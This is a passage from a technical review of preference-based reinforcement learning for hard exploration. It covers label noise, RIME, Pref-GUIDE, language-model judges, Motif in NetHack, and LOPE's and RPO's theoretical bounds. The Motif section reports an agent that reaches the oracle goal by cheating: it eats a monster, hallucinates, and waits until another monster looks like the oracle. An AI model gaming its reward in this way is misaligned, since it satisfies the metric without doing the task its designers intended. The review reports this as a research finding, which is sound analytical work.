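| Task | Longest episode (steps) | Steps per subgoal | Methods reported to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 225 | 15 | Hand-designed skills; SAC with a dense reward |
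| Pick and place | 50 | 7 | None |
| Push | 50 | 7 | SAC with a dense reward |
| Hollow block | 100 | 10 | None |
| Kitchen | 225 | 15 | None |

PIPER exceeded 50% success on hard tasks where most other methods made little progress. It also beat a version of PEBBLE that had the same kind of program-generated labels and hindsight relabelling but no hierarchy, which is fairly direct evidence that the hierarchy helped. A version of PEBBLE with real human preferences did poorly on every task, but the paper doesn't report how many labels this version received.

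Hindsight relabelling greatly sped up learning on the pick-and-place and push tasks but made little difference in the maze and the kitchen. The feasibility term also helped most on the pick-and-place and push tasks.

On every task except the maze, the low-level policy also learned from one human demonstration. In the pick-and-place, push and hollow-block tasks, the goal is a position for the block. If the gripper never touches the block, every state in the episode corresponds to the same goal, and the agent learns nothing from relabelling about how to move the block. The demonstration may have helped the agent start moving it.

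### What these methods require

All these methods need goals that can be expressed as states. In the grid, if the states didn't record whether the agent has the key, HuGE could send the agent back to the door without it. Some tasks can't be expressed as a final state, because a backflip ends much as it began and the grace of a gait depends on the movement itself.

The agent must also reliably return to a state or reach a proposed subgoal, which was an assumption of the earlier milestone calculation. Mistakes that can't be undone make returning harder. In the drawing experiment, every stray line stayed on the board until the end of the episode, so Torne and colleagues limited exploration to a few steps and expanded it slowly.

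HuGE, GEAR and MENTOR also need an annotator who can judge progress rather than straight-line distance. PIPER doesn't need one, but until the agent first finds the treasure, PIPER's labels can't show which reachable places are on the way to it.

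## Who gives the comparisons and what their errors cost

Scripted teachers supply most of the labels in experiments on preference-based exploration. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithm on people other than the study's own authors, and only 41% of the studies with human participants included non-experts.

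| Annotator | What it sees | What it costs | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted teacher | The reward at every step | Almost nothing per label, but somebody must write the reward | Follows the reward even where it misleads the agent |
| Person | Video of each segment | A few seconds per pair, plus waiting | Slips, changing standards, guesses on similar pairs |
| Language model | A text version of the segment or event | A fee per query or a dedicated server | Guesses, answers that depend on order or wording |
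| Vision-language model | Images | Usually more than text | Can miss movement that a single image doesn't show |

People giving comparisons can spend longer waiting than labelling. In a study by Muslimani and Taylor, participants gave 40 or 48 comparisons in sessions of 1 to 1.5 hours. At five seconds each, 48 comparisons would take four minutes. Tu, Sun and colleagues argue in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (AAMAS 2025) that most online methods use a scripted teacher because people would need to be available during training.

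### Which errors do the most damage

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, used four kinds of unreliable scripted teacher from B-Pref, a benchmark published in 2021:

- The Equal teacher calls a pair a tie if the two total rewards are close.
- The Skip teacher gives no answer if the total rewards are small.
- The Myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of each segment.
- The Mistake teacher reverses the correct answer with a fixed probability.

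The table shows how PEBBLE did with each teacher, averaged over five runs.

| Teacher | Two-legged walker (return) | Four-legged walker (return) | Using a hammer (success, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 877 | 620 | 37 |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 53 |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 55 |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 48 |
| Mistake, 30% of labels | 431 | 125 | 9 |

Results varied so much between runs that the apparent gains from ties and skipped questions may be due to chance. Reversed labels clearly did harm, but there is no sign that ties or skipped questions did. LOPE also did best in the grid when none of its preferences were wrong.

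These tasks have dense rewards, though. In the grid with the key, door and treasure, a Skip teacher that used the sparse reward would skip every comparison until the agent reached the treasure. A Myopic teacher, even one that counted picking up the key as progress, might ignore a pickup at the start of a clip and judge the clip by the wandering that followed.

People also disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. As *PrefMoE* (2026) describes, when four annotators see the same two robot trajectories, one may prefer the first, another may prefer the second, a third may call a tie and the fourth may skip the question. *PrefMoE* trains several reward models and blends their scores with weights that depend on the trajectory, so that no single model has to average incompatible preferences. It reports that this produces more reliable policies than a single reward model does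 on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks.

If errors are random, it is possible to calculate how much information they destroy. A label that is wrong with probability ε carries at most

$$1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of information.

| Error rate | Bits per label | Labels needed to match one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
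| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |

### Why early labels are the least reliable

When exploration is hard, early episodes look alike, which makes them harder to label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the better of two segments 95% of the time if their total scores differ by 3, but only 52% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

Suppose 1 clip in 100 shows the agent picking up the key, and an annotator compares 1,000 random pairs. About 20 pairs will include a pickup. If the annotator gets 5% of those wrong, about 19 labels will correctly favour the pickup. The other 980 pairs show aimless movement, and if the annotator has to choose a winner, nearly all of those labels will be arbitrary. Allowing ties removes most of this noise. PB² instead reduces it by training agents whose behaviour is easier to tell apart.

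Tu and colleagues use the term query ambiguity for comparisons in which a person can't clearly tell which segment is better. In their example, a robot arm has to press a button. It moves too far upward in one segment and makes a smaller movement to the left and backward in the other. A person could compare the smoothness of the movements or the distance to the button, but it isn't clear which segment is the better attempt. Tests with scripted teachers can hide this problem because a scripted teacher compares exact rewards and so always gives an answer.

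### Filtering suspect labels

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, builds on PEBBLE and checks each label against the reward model's prediction. If the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 0.82, it gives the opposite label at most 0.18, so the annotator probably reversed any label with a probability below 0.18.

The filter expresses this in terms of loss, which for a definite choice is −log P̂, where P̂ is the predicted probability of that choice. If ρ is the largest loss among the labels that the filter kept in the last update, the new cutoff is

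$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

The first two terms, with α set to 0.5, approximate the lowest loss that a reversed label could have. The last term allows for unfamiliar data, where s is the standard deviation of the losses and β_t falls from 3 to 1 during training. With ρ at 0.2 and s at 0.5, the filter at first drops labels whose probability under the model is below 4%, and later those below 11%. If the probability is below 0.1%, RIME instead reverses the label and trains on it.

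RIME also changes PEBBLE's transition from initial exploration to learning from comparisons. Cheng and colleagues found that performance drops sharply during this transition, especially with wrong labels, because a poor reward model quickly erases what the policy learned while exploring. RIME therefore trains the reward model to predict the novelty bonus during the initial exploration, and keeps both that model and the value estimates when the comparisons begin.

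The following results average ten runs at each of five error rates, up to 30%, with a Mistake teacher. The first three rows show returns, and the others show success rates in percent.

| Task | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 838 | 692 | 584 | 537 |
| Running robot | 602 | 605 | 424 | 539 |
| Four-legged walker | 416 | 209 | 153 | 140 |
| Pressing a button | 86 | 50 | 27 | 43 |
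| Sweeping an object into a hole | 52 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Using a hammer | 42 | 26 | 12 | 6 |

When the teacher made mistakes, RUNE did worse than plain PEBBLE on all six tasks, although its exploration bonus had helped with an error-free teacher. One likely reason is that wrong labels make the reward models disagree about familiar states too, so the bonus no longer points to states that need exploring.

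RIME still needs many labels when errors are common. With 10,000 comparisons on the button task, its success rate was nearly 100% when 10% of the labels were wrong, but 39% when 30% were wrong. Doubling the comparisons raised the 39% to 80%. On the two-legged walker with 30% errors, neither filtering nor the new starting point improved much on PEBBLE's return of 431 by itself, but using both raised it to 741.

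RIME's filter can reverse correct labels in tasks that require detours. Suppose the reward model has learned to assign higher reward near the door, and the annotator correctly prefers a segment in which the agent walks away to fetch the key. If the model scores the steps of that segment 0.14 lower on average, the total over 50 steps is 7 points lower, and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers it is about 0.09%. RIME would then reverse the label, even though it is the most useful one the annotator could give.

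### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the Hopper robot to do backflips. The students knew only the aim of the task and gave 100 comparisons. Nearly 40% of these comparisons disagreed with a reward function that experts had written, but RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and did much better than PEBBLE with the same comparisons.

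If those disagreements were random errors, the 100 labels would carry only about 3 bits of information, which is very little for teaching a backflip. RIME had also performed poorly in simulation with 30% errors and far more labels. More plausibly, many of the students' choices were reasonable but differed from the experts' formula, or most of the errors concerned pairs that were nearly equal. The test is encouraging about non-experts, but it doesn't show that RIME can tolerate 40% random errors. Like the backflip trial with PEBBLE, it doesn't test exploration for a distant goal.

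### Turning live scores into comparisons

In GUIDE, an earlier system, a person watches the agent live and gives it a running score between −1 and 1. These scores guide the agent alongside the sparse reward, and a reward model learns to predict them so that training can continue after the person leaves.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found that people often gave very different scores to similar behaviour at different times. They suggest that early in training people reward an agent for trying, and later expect it to head for the goal. Their plots clearly show the inconsistency, but carelessness could produce a similar pattern.

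Pref-GUIDE therefore compares only scores that a person gave within the same five-second window. Each window contains 10 scores, which form 45 pairs. A pair counts as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores of 0.30 and 0.36 tie, while 0.55 beats 0.30. If the window moves forward one score at a time, 10 minutes of feedback produce about 10,800 different pairs, and the person never has to compare two recordings.

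Ji and Chen used recorded feedback from 50 people on three games that the agent plays from images. In Find Treasure and in Hide and Seek, each person had guided an agent for 10 minutes, and the agent then trained for another 50 minutes without them. In Bowling, the agent trained for 5 minutes with guidance and another 15 without it.

Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games with feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, but fell slightly behind it in Find Treasure with feedback from all 50 people. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each pair and used the degree of agreement as the label. If 35 of the 50 models score one behaviour higher, its label is about 0.7 rather than 1. This version did best in every game with either group's feedback. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, it also beat an expert-written reward for distance and for the area explored.

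This is some of the better evidence that human judgement can guide exploration. In one Find Treasure example, the vote favoured an agent that explored the map over one that stayed near its starting point. However, 50 people giving 10 minutes each is more than eight hours of feedback, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. Comparisons within five seconds may also be of little use for judging rare milestones. They can show that picking up the key was better than the step before it, but they only indirectly compare an agent that has the key with one that was still searching several minutes earlier.

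### Saving labels with bad data

Muslimani and Taylor reduce labelling by teaching the reward model what poor behaviour looks like before anyone answers a question. Their method, SDP (sub-optimal data pre-training), works as follows:

1. It collects 50,000 steps from an agent that acts randomly.
2. It gives every step the lowest possible reward and trains the reward model on these labels.
3. It puts the same data in the agent's memory and lets the agent practise briefly, so that its behaviour changes.
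4. It starts asking for comparisons, using only the new behaviour.

On nine simulated robot tasks, adding SDP to PEBBLE, RUNE, MRN or a fourth method significantly improved either learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations, and never made either significantly worse. In a test with 16 people, who taught agents to swing up a pendulum (40 comparisons) or a pole on a cart (48 comparisons), SDP beat PEBBLE on both tasks in learning speed or final performance.

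The method assumes that random behaviour contains nothing worth keeping. In the grid, 50,000 steps make about 208 episodes. If the agent picks up the key in 1 in 100 episodes, about two of the 208 include a pickup, and SDP gives those steps the lowest reward too. Later comparisons would have to correct this, so removing any episode with visible progress first would be safer.

### Language models as judges of robot trajectories

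Tu and colleagues replace the scripted teacher with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Their method, RL-SaLLM-F, describes each segment as text, using the positions of the gripper, the object and the target. It then prompts the model to choose the better segment, and does so again with the order reversed. The method discards the pair if the two answers conflict.

Next, the method prompts the model to write an improved version of the better segment, starting from the same state. It adds this imagined segment to the training data, labeled as preferred to the real one. The imagined movement may be physically impossible, but this matters little because the reward model needs only states to score, and the policy never copies the movement.

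On the button task, PEBBLE with labels taken directly from a language model agreed with the scripted teacher only 58% of the time and performed poorly. Reversing the order of the segments raised agreement to 65%, and adding imagined segments raised it to 72%. Part of the second increase occurred because the agent improved and produced segments that were easier to compare. Across four tasks, the complete method discarded 34% to 38% of pairs and agreed with the scripted teacher on 65% to 72% of the labels it kept.

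With 2,000 queries per task, RL-SaLLM-F performed about as well as, and sometimes better than, PEBBLE with a scripted teacher on eight robot-arm tasks. It did much worse without the imagined segments. GPT-4o produced better labels and policies on the one task where it was tested, but cost about 20 times as much per token.

Comparisons are usually limited to states that the agent has reached. Imagined segments partly overcome this limit because they can include states it has never reached. But the language model can write a path to the target only because the text contains the target's position. In the grid, it could suggest a route through the key and the door if the text also gave their positions. If the key's position were missing, the route would be a guess, and the reward model might send the agent to the wrong place.

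*LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also has a language model compare trajectories during training. The comparisons train a preference predictor that guides the policy towards behaviour a person has described in words. The paper reports that four-legged robots learned particular gaits and backflips, which standard hand-written rewards and rewards written by language models failed to teach. This is evidence that language models can judge the style of a movement, but it doesn't show whether their judgements help an agent find a distant goal.

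### Motif's comparisons in *NetHack*

The clearest evidence about sparse rewards comes from *NetHack*, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and episodes that can last tens of thousands of steps. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used the short messages that the game displays on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of these messages, and a reward model learned from its choices. The agent then received the following bonus for a message m:

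$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}\big[r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon\big]\, \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}$$

Here r_φ is the learned score, ε is a cutoff that removes low scores, and N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. If β is 1, opening a third door earns a third as much as opening the first. The bonus therefore favors events that are both useful and new in that episode.

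Motif made substantial progress in two tasks that reward the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the game's reward alone, or on that reward plus a novelty bonus, never succeeded. Training on Motif's bonus alone also led to a higher game score than training on the score itself.

This is partly because the language model rates progress. It favours opening a door even before the agent has found anything behind it, much as a person would favour picking up the key in the grid. But its only input is the message, which doesn't show whether that door leads anywhere useful.

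On a harder task, which rewards finding a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon, Motif succeeded about 30% of the time, but mostly by cheating. The agent almost never left the first level. It killed a certain monster, ate it and began to hallucinate, then waited until another monster looked like the oracle, which counted as success. The agent didn't learn this trick from the game's reward alone. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning, the agent learned to go down and look for the real oracle. Small differences in labels can therefore produce very different behaviour after long training.

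### Labelling while the agent explores

Motif collected its messages from agents that had trained for a billion steps on the game score, which is a fairly dense reward. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, remove the need for this data with ONI, which labels the agent's own messages during training. A separate server runs the language model, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the labels.

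One study tested three ways of using a language model's feedback on game messages. The first stores whether the model called a message helpful and looks up the answer when the message reappears. The second trains a classifier on these answers, so it can also score new messages. The third asks for comparisons, as Motif does. The classifier matched Motif on every task except finding the oracle, where it still did well, and the comparisons gave no significant advantage over it. In this setting, the language model's knowledge of the game seems to matter more than whether it is expressed as comparisons.

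A simpler method, which scores messages by how closely their words match a description of the goal, performed almost as well as ONI on these tasks. But it failed completely without a bonus for events that were new in the episode, and unlike ONI, it couldn't distinguish "collect gold but do not kill monsters" from the reverse. Success in *NetHack* therefore depends partly on informative messages and the novelty bonus, as well as on the language model's judgement.

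The evidence on model size is mixed. Motif did better with larger versions of Llama 2 on one of the staircase tasks, but when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif on two tasks, they found no significant difference between the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. All these models, like GPT-4o-mini, date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may label more accurately. But a query would still be ambiguous if neither segment showed any progress.

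ONI labelled about 810,000 messages over two billion steps. A person taking four seconds per message would need 900 hours to do the same. But the classifier performed about as well with only 1% of the labels, or about 8,100, which a person could provide in about nine hours. People may therefore be able to supply enough labels, although neither *NetHack* study tested human annotators.

Human annotators might also find these messages easier to judge than video. Two clips of an agent in a dungeon can look almost the same, while a message that a hidden passage has appeared makes the difference obvious. Most robot tasks have no such messages, and a new task may not resemble anything in a language model's training data. A person would then have to decide which events count as progress, as Wang and colleagues did when they chose LOPE's nodes.

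## What has been proved about improvement and sample complexity

A proof about a learning algorithm can support three different claims. A proof of improvement shows that one update doesn't lower the policy's expected return. A proof of convergence shows that the policy eventually becomes the best possible. A proof of sample complexity also shows how many episodes and comparisons the agent needs to get there.

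The earlier task with 20 steps and two actions shows how much these guarantees differ. An agent that never finds the reward has a return of zero before and after every update, so it never gets worse, but it also learns nothing. An agent that acts at random until it succeeds, and then repeats its success, reaches the best policy, but only after about a million episodes. Whether comparisons make exploration practical depends on sample complexity. Wang and colleagues prove an improvement result for LOPE, but most sample-complexity theory concerns other algorithms.

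### LOPE's guarantee for one iteration

LOPE changes the policy twice in each iteration, from π_k to π_{k+½} in the reward step and then to π_{k+1} in the guidance step. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy, Theorem 1 in the 2024 version is

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} \;-\; 2\beta\epsilon_b\,\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \;-\; \epsilon_k\sqrt{2\delta}\,\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

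The symbols have the following meanings:

- π_b is the guiding policy, an imagined policy that would produce the trajectories in the preferred set.
- Δ is a margin by which π_b must beat the policy it guides. In every state, its actions must have an average advantage of at least Δ.
- β is the largest KL divergence in any state between the new policy and π_b.
- δ is the size of each trust region.
- ε_k and ε_b are the largest advantages, positive or negative, that any action has under π_k and π_b.

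The proof relies on a standard identity. The difference in return between two policies equals the discounted sum of the advantages that one collects, measured against the other. If π_b has an average advantage of 0.5 in every state, it earns at least 0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), or 50 points, more than the policy it guides. (An episode that stops after 240 steps collects about 91% of that.)

The reward step estimates its gain from the states that the old policy visits. The new policy visits slightly different states, so the step may lose up to the last term in the formula. For the guidance step, the proof first considers moving from π_{k+½} all the way to π_b, which would gain at least Δ/(1 − γ). LOPE doesn't reach π_b exactly, and the middle term is meant to cover the possible loss from the remaining difference.

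Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences add Δ/(1 − γ) to TRPO's guarantee, so LOPE can learn faster. This conclusion leaves out the bound's middle term. With that term included and γ at 0.99, LOPE's bound is higher than TRPO's only if β is below about 0.005 × Δ/ε_b. Even a higher lower bound would not show that LOPE learns faster, because the theorem does not include the number of episodes.

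### Putting numbers into the bound

An average advantage cannot exceed the largest one, so Δ is at most ε if all the largest advantages equal ε. The table compares the largest possible gain with the reward step's penalty alone, using an illustrative trust region of 0.01.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible gain | Penalty from the reward step | Trust region needed for a positive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
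| 0.9 | 10ε | 13ε | below 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100ε | 1,400ε | below 0.00005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000ε | 141,000ε | below 0.0000005 |

At the discount factor Wang and colleagues use, 0.99, the bound is therefore negative even without the middle term. If the largest advantage is 10 points, the theorem allows a single iteration to lower the return by 13,000 points in a grid where no policy can have a return above 200. The theorem cannot rule out that LOPE makes the policy worse, though it doesn't show that this happens.

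A trust region of 0.00005 lets an update raise an action's probability from 50% to only 50.5%, whereas 0.01 allows about 57%. With the smaller trust region, going from 50% to 99% would take roughly 140 updates instead of 10. The settings for the 2024 experiments include PPO's clipping parameter but no value of δ. In the grid, that parameter is 0.3, so PPO's objective still rewards raising an action's probability from 50% to 65% in one update. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.046, about 900 times the δ required in the table.

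### An error in the middle term

The middle term is too small when β is very small. For example, in a never-ending game with a single state, one action earns 1 point and the other earns nothing. A guiding policy that picks the better action half the time has a return of 50, and a new policy that picks it 49.9% of the time has a return of 49.9. Here ε_b is 0.5 and β is 0.000002, so the middle term allows a loss of only 0.02, but the actual loss is 0.1.

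The mistake comes from a lemma in the appendix, which puts the cost of differing from π_b at zero for the first step of an episode. Two policies can already choose differently at that step. A correct penalty is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\beta}\,\epsilon_b}{1-\gamma}$$

For β above 0.00005, the printed penalty is larger than this one, so the error is harmless. Below that value, the printed penalty is too small to be safe.

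With the correct penalty, the bound cannot be positive, however small the trust region is. The new policy is within β of π_b and within δ of π_{k+½}, so π_b cannot be much better than π_{k+½}. If the trust region holds in every state, Δ is at most (√(2β) + √(2δ))ε. At a discount factor of 0.99, this gives a gain of at most 100√(2β)ε + 100√(2δ)ε. The correct penalty cancels the β term, and the reward step's penalty of 9,900√(2δ)ε is 99 times the remaining gain for any δ.

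There is a simple repair. If π_b beats π_k itself in every state by at least Δ, the proof can go straight from π_k to π_b and skip the reward step:

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta - \sqrt{2\beta}\,\epsilon_b}{1-\gamma}$$

With Δ at 0.1, ε_b at 1 and β at 0.001, this guarantees a gain of about 5.5 points. The guaranteed gain is positive whenever β is below 0.005. But the repaired theorem shows only that a policy close enough to a better one is itself better, so the guarantee depends on whether such a guiding policy exists and whether LOPE gets close enough to it.

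### Whether the preferred set supplies a guiding policy

As stated, the theorem also assumes that π_b maximises TRPO's estimate of the return. Such a policy always takes the action with the highest advantage and gives every other action zero probability. A typical policy network gives every action at least a small probability, so its KL divergence from π_b is infinite and the bound is minus infinity. The proof never uses this condition, so the theorem holds without it.

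The requirement that π_b be better in every state is harder to avoid. Eight stored episodes of 240 steps contain at most 1,920 different states, and the grid has about 2,800, so for at least 30% of the grid's states the preferred set gives no information about what π_b does. Preferred trajectories also include detours, and an action that leads into a dead end may be worse than the policy's average in that state.

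Wang and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because a trajectory that the annotator prefers will probably do better than a policy that is still training. This is plausible for the whole trajectory, but not for each step. As evidence, they show that the MMD distance between the policy and π_b stays large for most of training. A large distance shows that the two behave differently, but not that π_b is better. It may even count against the theorem, because a policy that stays far from π_b is likely to have a large β.

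LOPE also reduces a different distance from the one in the bound. MMD compares visited states, while β compares action probabilities. If two agents circle a pillar in opposite directions for many laps, they visit the same cells about equally often, so their MMD is close to zero. But if each chooses its own direction 99% of the time, their KL divergence is about 4.5 in every cell, whereas the example for the repaired bound required less than 0.005.

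Even if all these conditions held, the guaranteed gain would be close to zero when the agent most needs help. If an unguided policy has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching each of three milestones from the one before, it finds the treasure in one episode out of a million. If the treasure is worth 73 points, the policy's expected return is about 0.00007. A guiding policy that always picks up the key but does no better after that succeeds in one episode out of 10,000 and has an expected return of 0.0073. The gain is less than a hundredth of a point, although the expected wait for the first treasure falls by a factor of 100. If the current policy has no chance of reaching the treasure, every advantage is zero and no policy can satisfy the assumption.

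The theorem doesn't explain LOPE's success in the ant maze, although Wang and colleagues mention the guarantee in their explanation of that result. The experiment may well show that LOPE explores effectively there. The abstract of the November 2025 revision again lists a bound on performance improvement among the paper's contributions.

### What a proof about exploration would have to control

The milestone example suggests what a more useful theorem for LOPE might look like. Let p be the chance of reaching the next milestone from the last one, and q the chance that the policy repeats each milestone it has already learned. With k milestones, the expected number of episodes until the agent first reaches them all is

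$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{1}{p\,q^{\,i}}$$

The formula assumes that the annotator recognises every milestone the first time and that the chances are independent. For p = 0.01, it gives the following totals.

| Chance of repeating a learned milestone | Three milestones | Twenty milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 episodes | 2,000 episodes |
| 90% | about 335 episodes | about 6,500 episodes |
| 50% | 700 episodes | about 105 million episodes |

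The reliability q has little effect on the outcome over three milestones but decides it over twenty. A sample-complexity result for LOPE would therefore need a lower bound on q, which a small MMD alone doesn't provide. In the earlier example of a 100-cell route, an agent that followed the first half and then left the route had a squared MMD of only 0.010, although it reached no milestones in the second half.

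### Learning from one number per episode

Theoretical work on sample complexity often starts from an easier kind of feedback, in which the learner sees an episode's total reward but not which steps earned it. Wang and colleagues describe two such results from 2021. In one, *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor treat each total as a linear equation in the unknown rewards of single steps. If an episode in which the agent gets the key earns 1 point, and an otherwise identical episode in which it also opens the door earns 3, then opening the door must be worth 2. When the totals are noisy, their method estimates the step rewards statistically, and its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

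Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, drop the assumption that each step has its own reward, which depends only on the current state and action. This matters when a judgement depends on history that the state doesn't record, such as whether the agent fetched the key before it went to the door.

Comparisons are harder to learn from than total rewards because a label shows only which trajectory has the higher total, and the label is sometimes wrong. Early proofs mostly cover tabular problems, where the learner can keep a separate entry for every state and action. They include *Dueling Posterior Sampling* by Novoseller and colleagues (2019) and *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* by Xu and colleagues (2020). Posterior sampling means drawing a reward function at random, with probability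 proportional to how plausible it is given the evidence so far, and acting as if it were true.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) distinguishes regret bounds, which limit the total loss during learning, from PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, under which the final policy is, with high probability, within a chosen distance of the best one. Xu and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee, as do Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), who are not the group behind LOPE. Wang, Liu and Jin reduce learning from comparisons to ordinary reinforcement learning, so existing algorithms and their guarantees carry over. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that this reduction doesn't address how to ask for fewer labels or choose informative comparisons.

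### Sampling a reward and planning for it

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use random draws in a method called randomized preference optimization (RPO). They assume that the annotator's reward is a weighted sum of d known features:

$$r(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s,a)$$

In the grid, three features could record the moments when the agent picks up the key, opens the door and reaches the treasure. The learner knows the features but not their weights θ. Each round has five steps:

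1. It estimates the weights from all comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. It draws random weights around that estimate, with a wider spread for features that the comparisons have covered less.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which the proof treats as an oracle, finds a nearly optimal policy for the drawn weights.
4. The agent plays one episode with this policy and one with the policy from the previous round.
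5. The annotator says which trajectory is better.

The spread in step 2 comes from a matrix V that adds up the differences between the compared trajectories:

$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

Here x_i is the difference between the discounted feature totals of the two trajectories in round i, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. If λ is 1 and discounting is ignored, 100 comparisons between trajectories that differ only in whether they contain the key raise the entry for the key to about 101 and leave the entry for the treasure at 1. Before scaling, the standard deviation of the draws is then 0.1 for the key's weight and 1 for the treasure's weight.

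If the estimated weight of the treasure is zero, half of the draws make it positive, and the chance of at least one positive draw in five rounds is 97%. After a positive draw, the oracle must plan for a reward that favors reaching the treasure, even though no comparison has included a treasure. This resembles the agent of Osband, Blundell and colleagues, which kept one estimate for a whole episode. In both cases, the agent can travel a long way because it acts consistently on a random estimate.

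Exploration here comes from uncertainty rather than from what the annotator prefers. Even a label comparing two failed trajectories helps a little if they differ in some feature, because V grows and uncertainty about that feature's weight shrinks. The label adds nothing if the trajectories have identical features, because x is then zero.

Earlier methods with guarantees often used optimism instead of random draws. They searched for the pair of policies whose features differed most in uncertain directions, which is computationally intractable even in tabular problems. An ordinary exploration bonus is a sum over steps, so a planner can work backwards from the end of an episode. The optimistic bonus depends on the features of the whole trajectory, so a planner can't use that method.

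### How the horizon enters the bound

RPO comes in two versions. One explores purely to identify a good final policy, ignoring the current estimate when it draws weights. The other also tries to earn reward while it learns, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a bound on its regret over T rounds:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{(V^* - V^{\pi_t}) + (V^* - V^{\pi'_t})}{2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T \,\log^3(dT/p)}$$

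V* is the expected return of the best policy, and π_t and π′_t are the two policies compared in round t. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − p, where p is a failure probability chosen in advance. The theorem does not specify the constant C, so the formula shows how the regret grows but not how many comparisons a real task needs. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the average loss per round takes four times as many rounds, and keeping that loss the same with twice as many features takes eight times as many.

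The horizon is hidden in κ, which measures how flat the Bradley-Terry curve becomes between very unequal trajectories. If z is the largest possible difference between two discounted totals, then

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}, \qquad z = \frac{2BL}{1-\gamma}$$

where B limits the size of the weights and L limits the size of the features in one step. The table shows what happens when B × L is 0.1.

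| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Largest difference z | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 2 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 4 | 57 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 20 | about 485 million |

Doubling the effective horizon from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the regret bound by about 150 and the number of rounds needed for the same average loss by about 22,000. The guarantee is therefore very weak for long tasks with rewards at every step.

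Sparse rewards can allow a tighter bound. If the key, the door and the treasure each count once and are worth 1 point, two trajectories differ by at most 3 points, however long the episode is. A version of the bound that used this range would have a κ of about 22.

But the three features already contain most of the knowledge about the route. Without them, the learner might need a separate feature for each of the grid's 2,800 states, and d³ would rise from 27 to about 22 billion. Picking three good features is much the same job as choosing LOPE's nodes, as Wang and colleagues did.

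Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also compare their regret bound with three earlier ones, by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021); Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022); and Wu and Sun (2023). The table omits constants and logarithms, and H is the episode length.

| Result | Regret grows as | Type of environment | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano, Saha and Lee | κd√T | Tabular | Optimism, intractable |
| Chen, Zhong and colleagues | d√(HT) | Linear | Optimism, intractable |
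| Wu and Sun | d³√(κT) | Linear | Random draws |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | √(κd³T) | Any that the oracle can solve | Random draws |

If d means the same in each row, RPO's bound is smaller than the one by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee when κ is larger than d. With ten features, it is about 32 times smaller than Wu and Sun's. The bound by Chen, Zhong and colleagues avoids κ only by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with one in which the probability of a preference rises linearly with the difference in reward.

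### When preferences are too clear

A bound can get worse as the annotator becomes more certain, because a near-certain label shows which trajectory is better but hardly anything about how much better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the worse of two trajectories about once in 22,000 comparisons if the trajectories' scores differ by 10 points, and once in 163,000 if they differ by 12. Distinguishing these two cases would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

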